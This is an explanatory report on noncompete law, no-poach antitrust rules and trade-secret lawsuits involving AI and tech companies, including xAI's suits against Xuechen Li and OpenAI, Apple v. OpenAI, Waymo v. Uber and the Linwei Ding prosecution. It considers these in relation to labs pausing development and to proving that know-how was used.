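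Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also void nearly all employee noncompetes. Most other states enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable, and some set further limits. Massachusetts has capped them at 12 months in most cases since 2018 and requires employers to give something in return, such as half the employee's salary. Florida passed a law in 2025 allowing noncompetes of up to four years for highly paid staff. A lab that opened a large office there could keep its researchers from joining a rival for far longer than one in San Francisco could, though it might have trouble recruiting them.

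The United States has no national ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule against nearly all of them in April 2024. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the Commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The agency can still challenge individual employers' noncompetes as unfair competition.

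British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. British employers also use garden leave, in which a departing employee is paid during her notice period but may not yet work for her next employer. A noncompete begins after her employment ends. Both delay her move to a rival while her knowledge becomes outdated.

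Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using noncompetes for AI staff in the UK. Former employees said these lasted six months for some developers on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and up to a year for more senior researchers. Some people stayed on full pay throughout. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape.

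The computing power needed to get the same result from AI methods falls about threefold each year. If a researcher's methods were typical when she left and she spent a year on paid leave before joining a new employer, they could need three times as much computing power as the newest ones. Her skill would lose much less of its value, although she would be out of practice.

The British rules may change. In 2023 the government proposed to cap noncompetes at three months but passed no law. The next government opened a consultation in November 2025 on options ranging from a cap to a complete ban. The 2023 proposal would not have restricted garden leave, so employers could have made up some of the lost time with longer notice periods.

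### Why labs cannot agree not to hire from each other

Labs in California cannot use noncompetes to keep their staff, so they might be tempted to agree not to hire from each other. Such a no-poach agreement breaks American antitrust law, which treats it as a restraint on competition for workers. A lab can still decide on its own not to recruit from a rival.

In the 2000s, several of Silicon Valley's largest companies promised not to cold-call each other's employees. The US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over these promises in 2010, and the companies settled and agreed to stop. According to emails from a later lawsuit, when a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, and Google decided to dismiss the recruiter.

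About 64,000 employees brought that lawsuit as a class, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million in 2015, after the judge rejected an earlier offer of $324.5 million as too low. The other defendants had already paid $20 million.

Federal agencies have warned since 2016 that they may criminally prosecute "naked" no-poach agreements, which serve no purpose except to limit competition for staff. Prosecutors have had difficulty convincing juries, one of which acquitted the dialysis company DaVita in 2022. But employees who sue for damages face a lower standard of proof, and a frontier lab's researchers are paid so much that the damages could be very large.

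Courts are more lenient toward a no-poach clause when it is ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In Aya Healthcare v. AMN (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld a nurse-staffing agency's promise not to solicit the employees of another agency it was working with. Labs that agreed on a joint pause might argue that a no-poach clause was ancillary to it.

That argument would face a serious obstacle, because the pause itself would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that courts could not accept a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs could argue that a temporary safety measure is different, but they would take a considerable risk without authorisation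 from Congress.

California law might also be a problem. FordHarrison, an employment law firm, reports that the Ninth Circuit has read section 16600 as voiding contract terms that meaningfully obstruct someone's work. That ruling concerned a settlement between an employer and a worker. For contracts between businesses, California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges should weigh the effects on competition, so a narrow clause might survive.

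A no-poach clause would also do little to stop the most worrying leaks, because they would go to labs that had not joined the pause and would not be bound by the clause. If every signatory had paused, a researcher who moved between them could not immediately help her new employer train a better model. A clause might still help in a run-only pause, since members would keep competing to find better methods. The legally safest version would probably cover only named staff on a shared project, for a limited time.

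### Does free movement help an industry?

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's ban on noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The sociologist and planner AnnaLee Saxenian had credited a more open business culture, but Gilson thought the law came first. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, so engineers there were slower to join competitors or start their own firms. In California they moved freely, and the firms they joined could build on what they had learned.

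Each company would prefer to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, so no company would give up noncompetes alone, even if all of them would gain. In Gilson's view, California's ban solved this problem by accident, decades before the computer industry existed. Trade-secret law did not undo the effect, because companies found it slow and costly to prove that a former employee had used a secret. Gilson counts the resulting spread of knowledge as a benefit to the district, but for a lab that pauses, it means know-how leaking to rivals.

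In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested the first step of the argument. Using monthly US survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry, they found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which points to state law more than to anything special about Silicon Valley. But Californians outside the computer industry did not move more often than workers elsewhere, although the state's ban on noncompete agreements covers them too. The law may matter only where workers already have strong reasons to move, as AI researchers do.

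*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) provides a better test of cause and effect. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform. The study used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with states that kept their bans. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more among specialists in narrow technical fields. Frontier researchers are specialists of this kind, but the study could only track people who patented, and few people patent training recipes.

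These two studies show that noncompetes reduce movement, but not that movement produces more innovation. Employers have long replied that it can produce less, because a company that expects its staff to take a discovery to a competitor has less reason to pay for the research. Jeffers (2024) found some support for this in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*. Established companies invested more when states made noncompetes easier to enforce, but people founded fewer new companies.

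*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that a typical increase in noncompete enforceability reduced overall patenting by 16–19% over the following ten years. Some of that fall might reflect secrecy, since a company that can keep its staff has less need for patents. Even so, the employers' argument looks weak for frontier AI. Labs in California have spent billions of dollars on research knowing that any researcher could leave for a competitor the following week.

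## xAI's lawsuits over engineers recruited by OpenAI

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*. xAI was based in Palo Alto, and California law voids noncompetes, so the company turned to trade-secret law. It sued one engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI in September. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco heard both cases.

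Most of what is publicly known about the departures comes from the two companies' court filings, and both companies had reasons to exaggerate. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had also helped found OpenAI and had already sued it several times.

### The case against Li

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, describes Li as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers. He joined in February 2024, the year he received his doctorate from Stanford, and helped to develop and train Grok. His job gave him access to components across xAI's whole technology stack.

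xAI paid Li partly in shares. It arranged for him to sell more than $4.7 million of them in June 2025 and another $2.2 million in July. He received the last payment on 25 July, and xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. According to the complaint, he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

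xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the alleged upload and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. The company sent him a demand letter the same day. It alleges that he met its representatives on 14 and 15 August with his criminal defence lawyer, admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, and gave them a handwritten statement with these admissions. Such a statement could be strong evidence, but the complaint paraphrases it and does not give Li's own words.

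On 18 August Li agreed to let investigators copy his accounts and devices. xAI says he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed on the day of the demand letter, and that his lawyer said Li could not remember it. The company then sued him for breach of contract, fraud, misappropriation of trade secrets and violation of a California law on computer access.

xAI claims that the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". The complaint offers little support for this. It describes the files only in general terms, as advanced AI technologies with better features than ChatGPT's, and it says xAI spent billions of dollars on its intellectual property as a whole. OpenAI already had frontier models of its own, so reading Grok's code could not have saved it anything like the full cost of developing Grok.

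### What the restraining order covered

Judge Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025 to prevent harm until she could hear fuller arguments. She found that xAI's evidence met the standard for such an order, but she did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

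Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), whose title still includes the word "proposed" from xAI's draft. The order gave Li three business days to hand over the devices and online accounts he had used since joining xAI, so that experts could examine them for up to 14 days. He could not use or disclose xAI's confidential information, or destroy any records of it. The order also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

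A California lab can't normally get such an order against an employee who has merely joined a competitor. xAI got it because it had evidence of copied files, and the restriction on Li's work would have ended once the files were gone. He could then have joined OpenAI with 17 months' experience of training Grok, although he would still have had to keep xAI's secrets. The order could protect the copied files much better than the know-how he remembered.

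Li never took up the job. OpenAI later confirmed that it had revoked his offer.

Li also faced a criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law reported that his lawyer was worried that some of the order's demands might produce evidence against him, despite the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Lin let Li identify the parts he objected to and asked both sides for written arguments. She did not think the ban on using the files or the limits on his work raised the same problem. Li later cited the Fifth Amendment in refusing to say whether he had shared any of xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

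The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. The case against Li was probably still active in March 2026, when xAI told the court that it hoped to get evidence against OpenAI through other litigation. No court appears to have decided whether Li took the files or gave them to anyone.

### Eight departures and one defendant

OpenAI was the only defendant in the second suit. Li appears to be the only one of the eight xAI sued separately, since Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) mentions just one other suit, against an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

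xAI claimed that OpenAI had recruited its staff as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. It made many of the key allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but cannot yet directly prove. OpenAI (2025) denied the scheme in its formal answer on 2 October. On the same day it filed OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), which goes through the claims employee by employee.

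| Former employee | What xAI alleged | What OpenAI replied |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | He gave OpenAI a presentation containing confidential information on 13 July, and copied source code later that month | The presentation did not happen, he sent OpenAI no code, and he never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | He copied source code to a personal device on 31 July, after accepting OpenAI's offer | He gave OpenAI no code, and xAI itself says he deleted it before he started |
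| A senior finance executive | He left in a "corrupt bargain" to use xAI's confidential information for OpenAI | He left because of unlawful activity he saw at xAI, and had no contact with OpenAI until weeks later |
| Five others | They had worked at xAI and then joined OpenAI | xAI does not accuse them of taking anything |

The companies also disagreed about how OpenAI had recruited Li. xAI alleged that OpenAI was not satisfied with his presentation and withheld a job offer until he had taken the source code. xAI also pointed to a link, which it believed led to cloud storage, that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li the day before the alleged copying.

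OpenAI replied that the link opened a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li had no permission to upload anything to it. It included the recruiter's emails in its answer. OpenAI says it sent the job offer on 28 July, three days after the date xAI gives for the copying. The timing fits both xAI's account and an ordinary hiring process that happened to finish that week.

OpenAI called the suit harassment meant to scare xAI's remaining staff into staying. It listed several senior people who had recently resigned from xAI without joining OpenAI, and noted that xAI's own founders had come from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also said it requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use a former employer's confidential information. This agreement helps OpenAI in court, but the company would find it hard to check whether a new engineer was following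 it.

xAI did not claim that the finance executive or the other five had copied or disclosed anything. It objected that the executive had moved to a similar role, working on data centres, after three months of access to its confidential information. xAI alleged that he had called its data centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI answered that he had been talking about the data centre team, and that the people on a team are not a trade secret. These six could still have brought a great deal of useful experience to OpenAI, but California law lets them do that.

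### The first dismissal

When a judge considers a motion to dismiss, she assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would make the defendant liable. She hears no witnesses, and the plaintiff usually has not yet been able to demand documents from the other side. OpenAI's claim that the presentation never happened therefore did not affect the result, because Lin had to assume it had happened.

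Before a hearing in early February 2026, Lin told the parties that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She granted it on 24 February in a 15-page order, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reported, but gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left at around the same time.

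Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), a lawyer's analysis of the order, explains how Lin reached this result. xAI mainly argued inducement, meaning that OpenAI had told or encouraged xAI employees to steal. It relied on the timing of the departures and on several departing employees' contact with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also alleged that Li and Fraiture had downloaded files while negotiating their job offers. Lin found that these facts did not plausibly show encouragement. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems or made either man's job depend on them.

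xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for what its employees did. An employer can be liable for wrongs that its staff commit as part of their work, even if it never asked for them. But Li had never been on OpenAI's staff. Mondaq points out that xAI's restraining order had helped to keep him out, and so made it harder to argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. The order may still have been worth it, since xAI's first concern was presumably to stop the files from reaching a competitor.

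Fraiture joined OpenAI on 2 September 2025, but according to OpenAI's motion, xAI itself alleged that he had deleted the code while still on garden leave. Lin found no allegation that any of the former employees had used stolen secrets once they worked for OpenAI.

Lin also rejected the idea that OpenAI was liable simply because it now employed people who knew xAI's secrets, holding that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". Otherwise, a lab could hardly hire a senior engineer from a competitor without breaking the law, because she would remember some of the competitor's secrets.

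OpenAI had contrasted xAI's claims with those in Flexport v. Freightmate, which Lin had allowed to continue in July 2025. Flexport, a freight company, alleged that a former employee still had its files while working for its competitor Freightmate, and that Freightmate had launched a product that functioned similarly to the stolen code. xAI reported nothing similar about OpenAI's models.

The ruling did not clear the employees. Courthouse News summarised it as finding that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the alleged thefts were significant.

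xAI asked for a six-month pause in the case so that it could gather more evidence. Lin refused on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued. This put xAI in a difficult position. Any records of what OpenAI's interviewers heard or did afterwards would be inside OpenAI, and xAI had little chance of seeing them unless its complaint survived.

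### The second dismissal

The new complaint focused on the presentation Li allegedly gave during his recruitment. Lin dismissed it too, on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets or that he disclosed them in a way that made OpenAI liable (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026), and this time she did not let xAI try again.

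xAI added details about the hiring process to support its allegation of inducement. It alleged that OpenAI had targeted Li because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which he had worked on for Grok 4. It also alleged that OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project and had arranged for Li to meet leaders of its teams in those areas.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California considered it routine to ask a candidate about past work. If such questions were enough for liability, employers could face it whenever they interviewed someone from a competitor. xAI replied that asking for a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods is different from asking about experience. But xAI had alleged only that OpenAI asked Li about "technical aspects" of a project, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that Li had to reveal secrets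 to answer. The ruling therefore doesn't protect a lab that explicitly asks a candidate for a rival's unpublished methods.

xAI also argued that OpenAI had encouraged Li by staying interested in him after the presentation. Lin accepted that continued interest could be a form of inducement, but only if OpenAI knew or should have known that he had just disclosed trade secrets.

xAI gave several reasons why OpenAI should have known. The interviewers worked in the same fields as Li and would have recognised the value of what he was telling them. They had probably signed confidentiality agreements themselves, so they should have realised that he was breaking one. His slides covered xAI's training recipes and the problems it had run into, and an engineer at xAI confirmed that they contained several trade secrets.

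Lin found this insufficient because it was unclear how much detail Li had given, and xAI had not claimed that he showed the slides. The xAI engineer's opinion did not help either, since an engineer at OpenAI might not know which of xAI's methods were secret.

The first slide was also marked "confidential material". For this to have warned the interviewers, Lin reasoned, xAI needed three things to be true, and each had an innocent alternative:

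- Li showed the first slide or read the label aloud. He might have used the slides only as his own notes.
- The interviewers understood the label to mean that the material was confidential to xAI. They could have thought it referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep his recruitment confidential.
- They realised that the material contained trade secrets. It might have been sensitive company information that did not qualify.

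She contrasted this with Genentech v. JHL Biotech, where the recipient was allegedly given a technical report bearing Genentech's name and marked confidential and internal, and was told not to show it to others.

Lin's reasoning is weakest if the slides were very specific. A specialist in post-training would know roughly what xAI had published about Grok 4, and might well recognise that an exact training schedule was unpublished. But xAI never told the court that the slides contained that level of detail. It could have asked to file them under seal, which would have let a judge see how much they revealed without making them public.

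xAI finally asked Lin to infer from Li's refusal to answer questions that he had shared its secrets. She replied that this still would not show that OpenAI knew what it was hearing.

### Receiving a secret without seeking it

Lin gave a second reason for rejecting the claim that OpenAI was liable for what Li had disclosed. Even if OpenAI had known that Li was revealing trade secrets, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers a company that acquires, discloses or uses a secret. Listening to a presentation could at most count as acquisition, which Lin read as requiring active conduct.

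Lin relied partly on Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel, a 2010 decision in which a California appeals court interpreted the same wording in state law. The court reasoned that people do not ordinarily "acquire" something inadvertently. Lin added that liability for passive receipt would come close to liability for mere possession, which she had already rejected.

xAI cited another 2010 case, JustMed v. Byce, in which the Ninth Circuit used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes coming into possession of something. Lin answered that JustMed concerned Idaho's law and did not deal with the difference between active and passive conduct. Both readings are reasonable as a matter of ordinary English. People do sometimes say that they acquired a cold, but a person who overhears a secret on a train would more naturally say that she had heard it.

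Using a secret heard in an interview is still a legal risk. Suppose a candidate mentions that her current lab got better results by doubling the share of code in late pretraining. Under Lin's ruling, the interviewers do nothing wrong by listening, as long as they did not ask her to reveal secrets. If they then try the change on their own model, their liability depends on what they should have realised when she told them. They may also have already wanted to test the change, in which case her remark would only raise its priority.

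### Whether anything reached OpenAI

Lin did not decide whether OpenAI had learned any of xAI's secrets, because she took the complaint as true and found it legally inadequate. OpenAI denies receiving any. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary on the first dismissal, notes that the court never reached the question of how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets.

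The filings give some reason to doubt that the copied files reached OpenAI. xAI held two of Li's laptops and his phone for a time and, according to OpenAI, had access to his email. xAI also claims to have a written admission from him. Yet by OpenAI's account, xAI never alleged that he had sent OpenAI the source code, and it would surely have done so if it had found any evidence. However, xAI says it could not get into the account that mattered most.

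This reasoning does not apply to what Li may have said in interviews. xAI's monitoring apparently caught the copying before Li's planned start date, but a conversation leaves no upload for security software to detect. By xAI's account, Li also gave his presentation almost two weeks before he copied anything.

The suits also don't show how often departing staff copy files. xAI accused two of the eight of doing so, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion about AI researchers in general. xAI chose which departures to include in its complaint, and the accusations against both men are unproven.

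A lab that pauses can get a court to act quickly against an employee who appears to have taken files, as xAI did when it obtained an order against Li five days after filing suit. xAI also tried for about nine months to hold OpenAI responsible and failed, even though it had alleged copying by two people. A paused lab whose researchers left with only their memories would have even less evidence.

### The appeal

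xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes the appeal as separate from Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure, which a jury had rejected in May because he filed it too late. The trade-secret appeal appears to be still pending.

The appeals court could disagree with Lin about passive receipt, since the decisions she cited came from lower federal courts and a state court. But to revive the claim based on Li's disclosure, xAI would also have to persuade the judges that OpenAI should have known it was hearing trade secrets, relying on the same complaint, which lacks details about the slides.

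## Soliciting secrets and proving that they were used

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after a judge dismissed xAI's suit for the second time. xAI had alleged little beyond OpenAI listening to a job candidate. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked candidates for secrets, knew they belonged to Apple and used them. The dispute concerns consumer hardware, such as batteries and metal finishes, not model training. But the same federal law would apply to a frontier lab that hired a rival's researchers.

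### What Apple alleges

OpenAI moved into hardware in 2025 by buying io Products, a start-up that former Apple designers helped found. More than 400 former Apple employees now work for OpenAI, according to The Daily Record's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*. Apple sued OpenAI and two of these employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used to run product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Liu is an electrical engineer.

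Apple says Tan asked candidates who still worked for Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". The parts allegedly included batteries and logic boards. One candidate reportedly said he hadn't known that people could take them from the office.

Liu allegedly kept his Apple laptop when he left and found a bug that still let him into the company's file servers. He told Alyssa Peng, a colleague still at Apple, in a message quoted in the title of The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, with some help from Peng, who joined OpenAI in April.

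Apple also claims that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by letting the supplier believe that Apple had agreed. Mondaq explains that xAI's case failed because it lacked allegations like these. The last column of the table gives hypothetical equivalents at a frontier lab.

| Apple's allegation | Why it matters legally | Possible equivalent at a frontier lab |
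|---|---|---|
| Tan asked candidates for parts and prototypes | Asking for a secret is active acquisition, not passive receipt | Interviewers ask for a rival's exact training schedule |
| Liu entered Apple's servers after joining OpenAI | He obtained files by improper means while on OpenAI's staff | A new hire uses a login to her old lab's code that still works |
| Tan gave recruits an internal Apple document about security checks on leavers | He knew what duties of secrecy they owed Apple | A manager warns recruits which logs their old lab will search |
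| A supplier used Apple's finishing technique for OpenAI | OpenAI used the secret | A contractor reuses one lab's private instructions for producing training data |

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft to discourage staff from leaving. It also says Tan told employees not to use other companies' confidential information (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit as speculation (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

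Mondaq expects OpenAI to rely on Hooked Media v. Apple, which Apple won as the hiring company. That precedent could help OpenAI defend its use of much of what 400 engineers remember about designing phones, but it would help far less with a battery that someone carried out of the building.

### Early rulings and OpenAI's counterclaims

Judge Edward Davila has not decided whether OpenAI stole anything. His main ruling so far concerns discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant records from the other. On 13 October he granted Apple early access to some records, including OpenAI's guides for interviewing Apple candidates and messages between Liu and Peng, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He refused early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes and batteries.

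At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the company then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The promise was voluntary, although Davila can enforce it. Apple, however, has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop.

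The early records seem to have helped Apple a great deal. On 30 November it asked to expand its complaint to cover 481 alleged secrets. Apple credits expedited discovery with uncovering them, according to *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026). *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reports Apple's new claim that Tan copied tens of thousands of files and his entire work email account to a personal computer.

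OpenAI has made similar accusations against Apple. In October it alleged that an employee who spent six months at OpenAI between two jobs at Apple had sent over 100 confidential files to his personal accounts, then described OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* reports that Apple said it had found no evidence for this.

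OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. It accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, pressuring suppliers, and limiting competition for engineers through its employment terms (Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*).

OpenAI also says Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal accounts, then makes those who resign to join a competitor leave the same day, before they can separate work files from personal ones. CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight* reports Apple's reply that it trains employees to keep the two kinds of files separate and does not pursue people who keep work files by accident. If OpenAI is even partly right, some of the files on former employees' devices are there by accident.

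The trial should begin on 19 July 2027, a year after Apple sued. Neither company has yet proved its claims.

### Waymo v. Uber

A similar earlier case involved Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He resigned in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber agreed to buy within months. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left.

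Waymo became suspicious partly because a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email. The email included a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked much like one of Waymo's boards for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

Waymo also had evidence of what Uber knew. A forensic report commissioned for the Otto deal recorded that Levandowski still had Google material, and Uber had agreed to protect him against some legal claims by his old employer. In May 2017 Judge William Alsup barred him from Uber's lidar work, and Uber fired him later that month.

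Yet Waymo had trouble proving that Uber had used its secrets. It cut its list of alleged secrets from more than 100 to eight by the time of the trial. Apple may likewise have to drop many of its 481 alleged secrets.

Waymo and Uber settled on 9 February 2018, after four days of evidence and before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but said he did not believe that any secrets had reached the company.

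The settlement is a poor guide to the value of Waymo's know-how, because Uber was also paying to end an embarrassing trial that it might have lost. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one file, which tracked the project's progress. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of the sentence.

### The criminal case against Linwei Ding

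Prosecutors can win a trade-secret case without showing that anyone used the secret. Federal law makes it a crime to copy a trade secret without permission while intending to benefit someone other than the owner and knowing that the copying will harm the owner. Copied files make such a case much easier to prove.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors told the jury he had copied text into Apple's Notes app and saved it as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

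The files described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work together. This know-how about the computers that train models would help someone build a data centre, but it doesn't cover how to train a model.

Ding was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies at the time. One, Rongshu, had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He founded the other, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make it look as if he was in the office.

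A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

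On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him. Ding is appealing.

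The jury could read the documents and mark which ones were trade secrets, and prosecutors had dates for the uploads. A jury could not examine a researcher's memory of a training recipe in the same way.

But the case provides very little evidence of what a competitor gained. Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets, Courthouse News reports, and his lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

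### Finding a method inside a model

It is much harder to tell from a finished model how a lab trained it than to inspect a metal finish under a microscope or compare two circuit boards. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab that has paused, and the lab suspects she told a rival about a better order of training stages. An improvement in the rival's next model would prove almost nothing, since the rival probably also used more chips, new data and ideas of its own.

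The lab would learn only a little more from the rival's weights, even if a court let the lab's experts see them. The file would show the network's size and structure, but not the changes that engineers tried and dropped. It also would not list the learning rate or the order of training stages, because their effects are combined in the same numbers. Tests can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data, for example if the model can recite it, but they are much less reliable for working out the whole data mix.

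The rival may also have lawfully found the method on its own, since frontier labs test many of the same ideas. Suppose the rival adopts the new order within three months of hiring her. The chance of that might be 60% if she told her colleagues about the new order and still 20% if she said nothing, so adoption is three times as likely if she talked.

A judge who first saw a one-in-four chance that she talked, or odds of 1 to 3, should now put the odds at 3 to 3, which is an even chance. That is not enough for a plaintiff in a civil suit, who has to show that the claim is more likely than not. These figures are invented, but they show that a suspicious coincidence can be real evidence and still not meet that standard.

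Matches in arbitrary details are much better evidence. If five unusual settings each had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching by accident, the chance that all five would match is one in 100,000. Mapmakers have caught copyists by drawing streets that do not exist, and a lab could put a harmless odd value in its recipe. But this would mainly catch people who copy files, because a researcher working from memory would probably round the value off or remember only the idea behind the recipe.

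Negative know-how is even harder to trace. If the researcher persuades her new lab not to test thirty changes that failed at her old one, the only sign is that the new lab never runs those experiments. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it found the changes unpromising.

### Logs, code histories and timing

The best evidence would be the rival's records of how it developed the method. Labs keep logs of the settings and results of their experiments, and version control software records who made each change to the code and when.

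| Record | What would suggest use of a secret | What would suggest independent work |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | The lab went straight to the right setting without a search | It was testing the same idea before she arrived |
| Code history | She added a nearly finished version in her first weeks | Her colleagues had built it up over months of drafts |
| Messages and meeting notes | Someone wrote that her old lab does it this way | Someone had proposed it after reading a published paper |
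| Plans for large runs | The lab skipped its usual small-scale tests | The small-scale tests came first and succeeded |

When a rival lab makes a change soon after hiring a specialist, the timing alone is weak evidence that it used her old lab's secrets. Labs often recruit a specialist because they have just decided to work in her field, so the rival would probably have made some changes there anyway. Changes that her old lab also made, but that she had no part in, are a useful comparison. If the rival adopted several of these at about the same time, the two labs probably reached the same ideas independently.

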